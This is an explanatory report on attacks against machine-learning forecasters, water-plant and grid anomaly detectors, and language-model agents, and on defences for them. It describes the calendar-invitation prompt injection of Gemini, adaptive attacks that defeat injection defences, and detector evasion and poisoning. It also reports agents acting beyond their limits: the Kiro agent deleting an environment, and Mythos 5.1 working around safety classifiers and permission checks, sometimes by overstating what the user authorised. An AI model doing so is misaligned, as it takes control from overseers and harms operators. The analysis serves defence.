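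A certified bound is stronger because it covers every possible attack of a given size. For the linear model, 0.6 is such a bound. For small neural networks, exact search methods can sometimes provide one. The 2023 work on demand forecasts finds its attack by mixed-integer linear programming, which can establish the largest possible shift within the attacker's limit and so give the defender a certified bound.

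But a correct bound may not help much. If it shows that an attacker could shift the forecast by 12%, the operator learns only that full protection requires a 12% reserve. Bounds are also hard to obtain for large models. According to Imgrund and colleagues, no certifiably robust weather models existed in 2025. Image recognition, where this research began, is not much further along. The 2026 verification competition produced no proofs for its traffic-sign networks.

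Detection has a poor record against new attacks. In image recognition, researchers have often broken published defences with attacks designed around them. In the weather study, testing a detector only on older attacks would have greatly overstated its reliability. Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a statistical check could notice the added noise, and assumed in the defender's favour that the normal amount of noise was constant and known exactly. Against two older attack methods, the check succeeded more than 95% of the time in five of six cases. Against their own method, which needed much less noise, it succeeded about 3% of the time for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain.

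Meteorological offices can sensibly check a learned model's forecast against one from the traditional physics-based systems they already have. But if staff compare the two only when the learned model predicts extreme weather, they will miss an attack that hides a storm. A disagreement also doesn't show which forecast is wrong, since learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier than traditional ones.

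### How much an attacker would need

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters and black-box if the attacker knows nothing about its inner workings. Li and colleagues exclude black-box attacks from their study, arguing that these take many queries and are easy to notice and stop. That is true of query-based attacks, but the substitute-model attack on Swiss demand needed no queries. Demand records are public in much of Europe, so keeping a forecaster's parameters secret protects it less than one might expect.

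Developers have published the parameters of many leading weather models. If they stopped publishing them, attacks would be much harder. An operational model produces a new forecast perhaps every 12 hours, so an attack that needed 1,000 queries would take about 500 days.

Changing the inputs is usually the harder part. If a utility gets its temperatures from one outside service, an attacker who broke into that service could alter the data directly. A weather satellite is much harder to attack, though Imgrund and colleagues point out that the attacker might be the government that operates it. In their tests, the researchers altered the finished description of the atmosphere, not the raw measurements. A satellite's readings are first combined with data from about a hundred other satellites and many ground stations, and no one has yet shown that the attack still works after that step. New observations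 also arrive before the target date, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception for days.

The damage from a false demand forecast would also depend on timing. It would be small on a mild spring night, when plenty of idle stations can start if needed, so an attacker would wait for a cold, windless evening with little spare capacity. Calibration does not prevent this, because it describes how often forecasts are wrong on average, not when they are wrong. Even the adaptive method whose guarantee holds for any data permits misses in 10% of cases, and those misses could all fall in the hours when reserves are lowest.

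Lockdowns and gas crises have already caused large forecast errors, whereas the attacks described here took place only in experiments. It therefore makes sense for an operator with a limited budget to start with measures that help in both cases, such as a second forecast from independent data, a reserve that grows when the forecasts disagree, and staff who can overrule the model. EDF's experts had to correct its forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the lockdown. They could do so because they knew about the lockdown from the news, but an attack would come without an announcement.

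## Attack detectors in water plants and power grids

Staff may not learn of an attack on a pump or valve until a tank overflows. Operators of water plants and power grids increasingly use machine-learning models to detect such attacks from equipment readings. These models can fail by missing an attack or by raising so many false alarms that staff stop checking them. An attacker who understands the model can try to cause either failure.

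### How a detector learns what is normal

Plants have long recordings of normal operation and hardly any of attacks, so developers usually train a detector on normal data alone. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce all of a plant's readings as its output. It learns to do this well for normal readings because they depend on one another. When a pump runs, for example, the flow downstream rises and the tank level falls. If the pump reports "off" while the flow continues, the network's output differs from its input because it was never trained on this combination.

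For n readings x₁ to xₙ and their reconstructions x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the error at one moment is

ε = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²],

and the detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold θ. Other detectors predict the next readings from the previous ones and compare the prediction with what arrives.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector whose developers set the threshold θ so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data fell below it. With one reading a second, the other 0.5% would cause 432 false alarms on a normal day. The detector therefore averages the error over a window of time before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

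### The SWaT testbed

Researchers often test detectors on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but complete treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant produces about five gallons (19 litres) of clean water a minute. According to *Security in Process* (2019), the water passes through storage, chemical pre-treatment, ultrafiltration, dechlorination by ultraviolet light and reverse osmosis. A sixth stage stores the water or sends it back for more filtering. Each stage has its own controller, and the plant has 51 sensors and actuators.

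*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers staged 36 attacks by falsifying sensor readings or reversing the state of pumps and valves. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) lists 26 attacks on a single point in a single stage and four on several points in several stages. Attacks take up about 12% of the four-day recording and last about 25 minutes on average.

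The staged attacks were easier to detect than a careful intruder's would be. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) points out that the attackers usually did nothing to hide the changes they caused. The timing of the attacks is also hard to label. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate such detectors, notes that the effects of an attack on SWaT can appear late and continue after it ends. A detector that raises an alarm during this time may get a lower score even if it is correct that the plant is still disturbed.

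### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector makes one decision a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so staff get about 86 false alarms a day, or some 31,500 a year. Suppose also that the plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year and the detector catches 90% of its 600 seconds. That adds 540 real alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

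540 / (540 + 31,535) ≈ 1.7%.

If the detector caught every second of the attack, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real, it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 58,000 normal seconds.

Attack detectors look much more reliable in published tests than they would be in a plant where attacks are rare, because attacks are common in the tests. Erba and colleagues tested their detector on recordings from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. It flagged 68% of the attack time with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and 77% of its alarms were real. In a plant with one ten-minute attack a year, only about 0.1% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be real.

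Grouping alarms helps most when the false ones are scattered. If false alarms were independent from one second to the next, three in a row would occur about once in 32 years, while a ten-minute attack would almost certainly trigger three in a row within seconds. But false alarms tend to come in runs, because an unusual but harmless valve setting can last for minutes. If the 31,535 false seconds came in ten-minute blocks, staff would see about 53 false events a year and one real one. Still only 1.9% of events would be real, but staff would have about one to check each week instead of 86 alarms a day.

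A live trial suggests that false alarms come in runs. Erba and colleagues ran their detector on WADI for seven hours with no attack, averaging its error over five minutes, and got two false alarms of ten minutes each. That is about seven a day, or 2,500 a year. Seven hours is too short for a reliable estimate, but even a tenth of that rate would mean 250 false events for each real one in the example.

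If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, checking 86 a day takes more than 14 hours. An operator who dismisses every alarm unread will be right more than 98% of the time, and will see no sign of the mistake until an attack occurs. Connecting the detector directly to a shutdown system avoids relying on the operator, but each false alarm then interrupts the water supply. At these error rates, a detector is better used to prompt an investigation than to control equipment.

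### Scores that random guessing can match

Researchers usually rank detectors by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attack time that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For years, many evaluations of these detectors applied a correction called point adjustment before scoring, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this on the grounds that plant staff care whether an attack was detected, not how many times. That is reasonable, but the correction favours programs that raise alarms at random, because one alarm during an attack earns credit for the whole attack, while a false alarm counts only for the second in which it occurs.

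In a recording where attacks of 1,500 seconds each fill 12% of the time, a program that flags one second in 100 at random will almost certainly flag at least one second of every attack. The adjustment then counts each attack as fully detected, so the program's adjusted recall is 100%. The program also flags 1% of the normal time, or 0.88% of the recording, so its adjusted precision is 12 / 12.88, or 93%. Its F1 score is 0.96 with the adjustment and 0.02 without it.

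In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the same effect on the real SWaT recordings when they retested seven published detectors and compared them with random guessing and very simple methods.

| Method, tested on SWaT | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (neural network) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
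| Overall size of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.895 | 0.833 |

Random guessing beat all seven published detectors when they were scored with point adjustment. Without point adjustment, they were all beaten by PCA, a standard statistical method that summarises the readings by a few weighted sums and measures what the summary leaves out. The neural networks also turned out to be doing something simple. A linear model that Sarfraz and colleagues trained to imitate one of them, GDN, scored 0.808.

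Other evaluation choices raise the scores too. These F1 scores use whichever threshold works best on the test recording, whereas a plant has to choose its threshold before the attack. Sarfraz and colleagues did this somewhat reluctantly, to match earlier work. Scores also depend on which sensors are included. GDN scored 0.347 on all 127 WADI sensors and 0.571 on a subset of 112 that some papers use.

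The attacks in the recordings may be too easy to detect. A method that measures only the overall size of the readings, without modelling how they depend on one another, outscored five of the seven published detectors on SWaT, so much of the attack time must differ from normal operation in a very plain way. How researchers divide the data also matters. If they randomly assign individual seconds to training and test sets, a detector may train on the seconds just before and after one it is tested on, when the plant was in almost the same state. Sarfraz and colleagues want researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark, but it remains among the most widely used, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026).

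Researchers have since proposed replacements for point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested several on six other benchmarks and found that none rewarded random guessing when the guesser had a single try. However, some failed when the guesser could report the best of several tries, and one popular measure failed after only three. Researchers who try many versions of a detector and publish the best one may unintentionally inflate their scores in the same way.

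### Hiding an attack from the detector

Detection rates on SWaT are mostly for intruders who don't hide their attacks. Erba and colleagues studied intruders who conceal an ongoing physical attack by altering the readings on their way to the detector. The study used WADI and BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 readings. The table gives the share of attack time that the detector caught.

| Readings the attacker can alter | No concealment | Replay of old readings | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker does not know it |
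|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, those of one controller | 60% | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| WADI, all 82 | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, those of one controller | 68% | 64% | 12% | 36% |

The attackers who did not know the detector had recorded the plant's normal readings and trained their own network to make abnormal readings look normal. The same method also worked against two detectors of other designs. Keeping a detector's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection. The same was true of the demand forecasts, which researchers attacked through a substitute model.

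A detector that flags only 12% of a ten-minute attack still raises alarms for 72 seconds, and one alarm may be enough. The live trial on WADI is more worrying. The detector flagged four of five manipulations, which lasted between one and 22 minutes, but none when the attackers concealed them. The attackers in that trial could alter every reading, which a real intruder may not be able to do.

An attacker who wants to mislead a forecast can search fairly freely for harmful inputs, but readings from a plant must be physically consistent. If a tank's inflow exceeds its outflow, its level must rise. An intruder who replays yesterday's steady level while today's flow meters show the tank filling creates a contradiction that the detector may notice. In several tests on BATADAL, the detector caught more of the attack when only some of the readings were replayed than when nothing was concealed.

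An attacker also has to do damage, and staying hidden can slow that down. Suppose an intruder wants a tank to overflow by making its level sensor read too low, so that the controller keeps filling it. The water is 600 millimetres below the rim, and the detector tolerates a mismatch of 2 millimetres a minute between the level sensor and the flow meters. To stay undetected, the intruder can let the false reading fall behind the true level by at most 2 millimetres a minute, so the overflow takes at least five hours. In that time an employee may notice the rising water, and a separately wired float switch would stop the pump regardless of the sensor reading. The detector can therefore be useful even if it never raises an alarm, but it no longer limits the speed of the attack if the intruder can also falsify the flow meters.

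### False readings in the power grid

Grid operators can check readings against physics more exactly, because the equations are known. In a common simplification, the power flowing from point i to point j of the network is

p = y × (θᵢ − θⱼ),

where y is a constant for the line and θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each point. A control centre receives more measurements than it needs to calculate all the angles. It finds the angles that fit them best, a step called state estimation, and treats a measurement that fits badly as faulty.

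For three points joined in a triangle by identical lines, the equation requires the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3 to equal the flow from 1 to 3. Readings of 30, 20 and 50 megawatts pass the check. If an intruder changes the first to 40, the sum is wrong by 10, and the control centre knows that something is wrong. But if the intruder also changes the third to 60, the readings pass again, and the control centre accepts them. An intruder who knows the equations and can reach enough meters can therefore use the same physical law that made concealment difficult to choose false readings that pass the check.

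*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites the coordinated attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 as evidence that intruders can cause physical harm through computers.

Some control centres now add machine-learning detectors to the traditional checks. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack on such a detector, which combines three neural networks and is meant to identify damaged power lines. The intruder damages lines, blocks the measurements from that area and falsifies a few readings just outside it. The intruder cannot query the detector but has seen some of its past outputs and uses them to train a substitute. The table shows the effect of altering at most nine readings by up to 25% each.

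| Simulated grid | F1 score | Damaged lines missed | Intact lines reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points, before false readings | 0.77 | 30% | 5% |
| 30 points, after | 0.52 | 44% | 50% |
| 118 points, before false readings | 0.75 | 25% | 30% |
| 118 points, after | 0.63 | 33% | 42% |

Random changes within the same limits lowered the F1 score only to 0.72 on the smaller grid and 0.71 on the larger one. The false alarms are part of the attack, because control-centre operators who believe half the intact lines in an area are broken will send repair crews to the wrong places.

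On the larger grid, however, the detector performed poorly even without falsified readings, wrongly flagging 30% of the intact lines in the affected area. The attack's false readings were limited in number, size and location, but they did not have to satisfy the power-flow equations. Ren and colleagues suggest combining the learned detector with a check against those equations, which would probably expose some of the false readings. They also recommend authenticating measurements at the most influential points, and encrypting or coarsening the detector's confidence scores so that an eavesdropper learns less from them.

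### Training a detector to accept an attack

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An intruder who can do this does not need to hide from the finished detector. Detectors are particularly at risk because they need retraining as plants change. Pumps wear out and demand varies with the seasons, so a detector that is never retrained raises more and more false alarms. But a detector retrained on recent plant data also learns from whatever an intruder did in that period.

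Suppose a detector accepts pressures within 5% of the usual value, and its operator retrains it every month on the previous month's readings. An intruder who keeps the pressure 4% too high sets off no alarm, and retraining makes that pressure the new usual value. If the intruder raises the pressure another 4% each month, it is 27% above its original value after six months, still without an alarm. The operator could catch this by checking each retrained detector against a trusted old recording.

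Training data can also become unreliable when the plant hasn't changed, for example if hours of attack data are mislabeled and stored as normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on 11 detectors by adding SWaT attack data to their normal training data, in amounts between 1% and 10% of the original. The table shows results for five of the detectors.

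| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reads 30 moments at a time | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder that reads one moment at a time | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest (random decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Contamination of 1% halved the first autoencoder's score. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 46 minutes of attack data. Adding random noise to normal readings did little harm at the one strength tested.

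The nearest-neighbour detector judges a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest example in the training data, so five planted examples of an attack make that attack look normal, however many other examples there are. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a small share of bad data has little effect on it. PCA also beat the neural networks in the tests by Sarfraz and colleagues. Ozbek and colleagues did find higher scores for neural networks on clean data, but a plant can rarely be sure that its data are clean.

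Their study probably understates the problem. They set each detector's threshold on correctly labelled data, but a plant with a contaminated archive might use that same archive to set the threshold. They also added existing attack data, whereas a capable attacker would search for the most harmful examples.

A large training set does not necessarily protect other kinds of model from poisoned data either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in experiments that roughly the same number of poisoned documents, about 250, could plant a hidden weakness in language models of different sizes, even though the larger models had learned from far more text.

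### Intruders with AI-written tools

The evasion and poisoning cases above are experimental attacks on AI, but intruders are already using AI to attack ordinary equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 advisory from five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), describes a campaign against a widely used family of industrial controllers. The intruders find controllers exposed to the internet and use AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to read and write the controllers' memory. The most targeted sectors include energy, water, chemicals and food. The agencies judge that the intruders are probably exploring the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later.

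The advisory does not name the intruders. About two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions allegedly involving Iranian actors, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026).

This campaign targets controllers that follow fixed rules, not learned models, so a plant that uses no AI is just as exposed. Siemens told Smart Industry, in *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, that the advisory describes no new vulnerabilities in the controllers. AI has made the attacks easier because people without the expertise to write such scripts can now obtain them quickly. It might also make evasion and poisoning easier, but the advisory reports neither.

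A process detector, which monitors water levels and flows, would miss the campaign in its present stage because reading a controller's memory doesn't affect either. Network monitoring is more likely to detect it, and doesn't need machine learning to spot some of the signs the agencies list, such as a connection from an unfamiliar computer or a write command outside maintenance hours. The process detector becomes useful only once the intruders start to move pumps and valves, and it may then have only minutes to give a warning that staff will believe.

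## Language-model agents with access to equipment and services

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it take actions through software tools, such as sending an email or switching on a boiler. An agent that reads messages from strangers may act on what they contain, so an outsider may only need to send a message to interfere with equipment the agent controls, whereas the intruders behind the 2026 Siemens campaign had to find controllers exposed to the internet. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, for example by deleting something it should have repaired or by making up a reading it does not have.

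### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Google's Gemini assistant can read a user's email and calendar, and on a phone it can operate household devices through Google Home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to make Gemini open an apartment's windows and turn on its boiler and lights. The title of each event contained instructions, which Gemini followed as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker needed the victim's email address, but did not need access to the model's parameters or gradients like those used to mislead the demand forecasts.

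Gemini consists of a main model, which plans how to meet a request, and specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone. Google had allowed only the main model to start another agent, and each agent kept its working text private and passed on only its output. But when a user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent's output included the event titles, so the instructions that researchers had placed in them reached the main model. The researchers had worded these instructions to take effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, such as a word of thanks, when the main model called the home agent.

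The study covers 14 threats. On Android phones, the same method started a video call that let the attacker see the user, and sent meeting titles and an email subject to a website. For one of the 14 threats, Nassi and colleagues relied on another researcher's earlier work instead of a new demonstration, and they described a self-spreading worm only as a possible extension. They ran every experiment on their own accounts. The attack depends on the victim's calendar settings, since a user can choose to accept invitations only from known senders.

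Nassi and colleagues rated the threats by adapting a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, timing, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the victim's involvement. Most of the attacks scored 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which averages 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as very likely.

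| Outcome | Risk without new defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Windows opened | critical | medium |
| User filmed in a video call | critical | medium |
| Emails leaked | critical | medium |
| Boiler or lights switched on | high | low |
| Calendar event deleted | medium | very low |

Ten of the 14 threats (71%) are rated high to critical in the text, though the figure in the abstract is 73%. The last column is the researchers' untested judgement of what a combination of defences would achieve.

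The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, months before publishing. Google now asks users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices, and filters suspicious links more strictly. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise malicious instructions. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. It called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the experiments switched on a real boiler.

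### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token:

P(tₖ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ).

Some of the tokens t₁ to tₖ come from the developer's instructions, some from the user's request and some from a stranger's email. The formula has no separate input for each source. Developers insert markers between the parts, but these markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. It usually gives them enough, but nothing inside the model guarantees that it will.

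SQL injection is an older, similar weakness. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and in the 1990s attackers found that they could type SQL commands into a web form and get the database to run them. Parameterised queries solved this problem by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so the database can't interpret the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, a technical director at the centre, warns developers not to expect a cure like the one for SQL injection. A language model does not distinguish data from instructions, so there is no separation to enforce, and prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI conceded much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt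 injection*.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all of an agent's tools. If a water utility's agent reads complaints from the public and can also adjust pumps, the utility should ask what would happen if anyone who wrote a complaint could adjust the pumps. If that would be unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

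SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL, and better defaults made it rare only after a decade of data leaks. David C fears that businesses will repeat this history by building language models into most of their software before similar protections exist.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many published defences meant to make models ignore injected instructions looked almost perfect at first, but their designers had tested most of them on a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one.

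Ten of the 12 defenses are meant to stop or detect injected instructions, and the table gives results for five of those ten. The other two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | as low as 1% | above 95% |
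| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | uses a second model to flag injected instructions | – | 71% |
| MELON | runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The automated attacks used trial and error. In one, a program generated an injection, tried it on the defended model, scored the result, altered the most successful versions and repeated. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all. Classifiers did badly partly because many successful injections look harmless out of context, like a routine note about company policy.

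These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see their confidence scores. An intruder with a single try and no feedback would do worse, so the percentages don't predict how often real attacks succeed. But they show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a system is secure.

The competition also casts doubt on the estimated risks for Gemini. Nassi and colleagues assumed that, with defences in place, an attacker would need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. This assumption lowers the average likelihood score to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If a computer science graduate could carry out the attacks, the average would be 1.33, and the risk rating of the window attack would return from medium to high. However, some of the proposed defences, such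 as requiring the user's confirmation, don't rely on a model to recognise an attack, and Nasr and colleagues did not test those.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that 1% of injection attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An attacker who can send many messages for free is more likely than not to get at least one past a defence that stops 99% of them. The attacker could also send one message to each of 10,000 users, which would compromise 100 of them on average, even if the attempts are not independent.

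Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if attempts were independent, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test of an Anthropic model by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% with ten and 99% with 100. For example, if half of all tasks were immune and attempts on the other half succeeded 2% of the time, the average would be 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts would succeed on only 43% of tasks, compared with 63% if all tasks were equally vulnerable.

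Developers publish such rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows figures from two of Anthropic's 2026 cards, those for Claude Opus 4.6 (as reported by VentureBeat) and Claude Opus 5 (as reported by The Decoder).

| Model | Task | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | the same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
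| Opus 4.6 | writing code in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | browsing the web, in 129 scenarios | not stated | 0% |

The same model can be very secure in one setting and insecure in another, so a single attack success rate for a model means little. Progress has still been fast. On Gray Swan's general test, the previous model, Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5%. Safeguards around the model also help, and Anthropic used them to cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in a browser test with an adaptive attacker.

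If attempts were independent, the 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts would imply about 13% over 100 attempts. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, so by the arithmetic for failure-free testing, the true success rate is probably below 2.3%. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

Later models have improved further. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, reports that Astra resists injection significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol already failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and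 outside content, which is how they would usually reach an agent in a plant.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Even if a model follows an injected instruction, the software around it can prevent harm by blocking the action. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do.

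In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, presented a more flexible design called CaMeL. Five of its ten designers also worked on the study that broke the 12 defences. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL works. One language model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text but cannot give the planner instructions. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program, calls the tools and stores the reader's answers as values.

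Suppose an operator asks an agent to read the day's maintenance messages and set pump 3 to the speed the duty engineer requests. The planner writes three steps: fetch the messages, extract the speed and set the pump. A malicious message can't make the agent open a valve, because no step in the plan opens one. But it can contain a false speed, which the reader may extract.

CaMeL deals with this by labelling every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which is ordinary code that allows or denies the call. In the example, the policy could deny any call that uses a speed that did not come from the duty engineer's verified account. This doesn't help if the engineer makes a mistake or an intruder takes over the account. It also doesn't prevent a false summary if the operator only asked the agent to summarise a malicious document.

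*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this kind of separation on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with attacks that a trained defence had failed to stop. None of 210 attacks succeeded. The agent remained useful in nine of ten runs, but this was an easy case in which the plan didn't depend on the web page's contents.

In the original evaluation of CaMeL, an agent using the defence completed 77% of a standard set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in tests for *ToolFence* (2026), partly because its planner must write longer programs.

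For plant work, the loss could exceed these averages. To diagnose a pump fault, a technician reads the alarm log and then decides which meter to check. A planner that can't see the log has to write a plan for every possible entry or go back to the operator after each step.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the planner's use of a restricted form of Python as another weakness, because the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. It also recommends combining CaMeL with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one that leaks data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

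### Kiro and the Amazon outage

An agent's permissions matter even when nobody attacks it. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed in an incident involving the company's own coding agent, Kiro. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but denies that they caused the failure.

The Financial Times, in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts that, according to the Financial Times's sources, Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* reports that the AWS interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected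 one region in mainland China.

Amazon blames misconfigured access permissions and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the problem affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company has since required peer review for access to live systems.

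The two sides also disagree about a second incident. According to The Decoder, a senior employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said the claim that it had affected AWS was entirely false.

The two accounts of the December incident are largely compatible. Access settings determine what an agent can do, and the agent's model determines which of those actions it takes. A conventional script with excessive permissions deletes an environment only if someone has written a command to do so, but an agent with the same permissions might take any action they allow, so an old mistake in the settings can start to cause harm. Requiring a second person's approval would help whichever account is right.

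Permission checks also have to be outside the agent's control. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. At that rate, a company whose agents produced a million outputs a day could see up to 100 such cases daily.

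### Fabricated answers

Language models sometimes state things that are false but plausible, such as a part number that doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this partly to the statistics of training. A model can learn a spelling rule from thousands of examples, but a person's birthday follows no rule and may appear in the training text only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. A pump's maximum pressure is the same kind of fact if it is printed in only one manual.

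Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will favour those that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers. If the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error, a guess earns on average

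p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, an error costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This works only if the model can estimate p reasonably well, so it depends on calibration.

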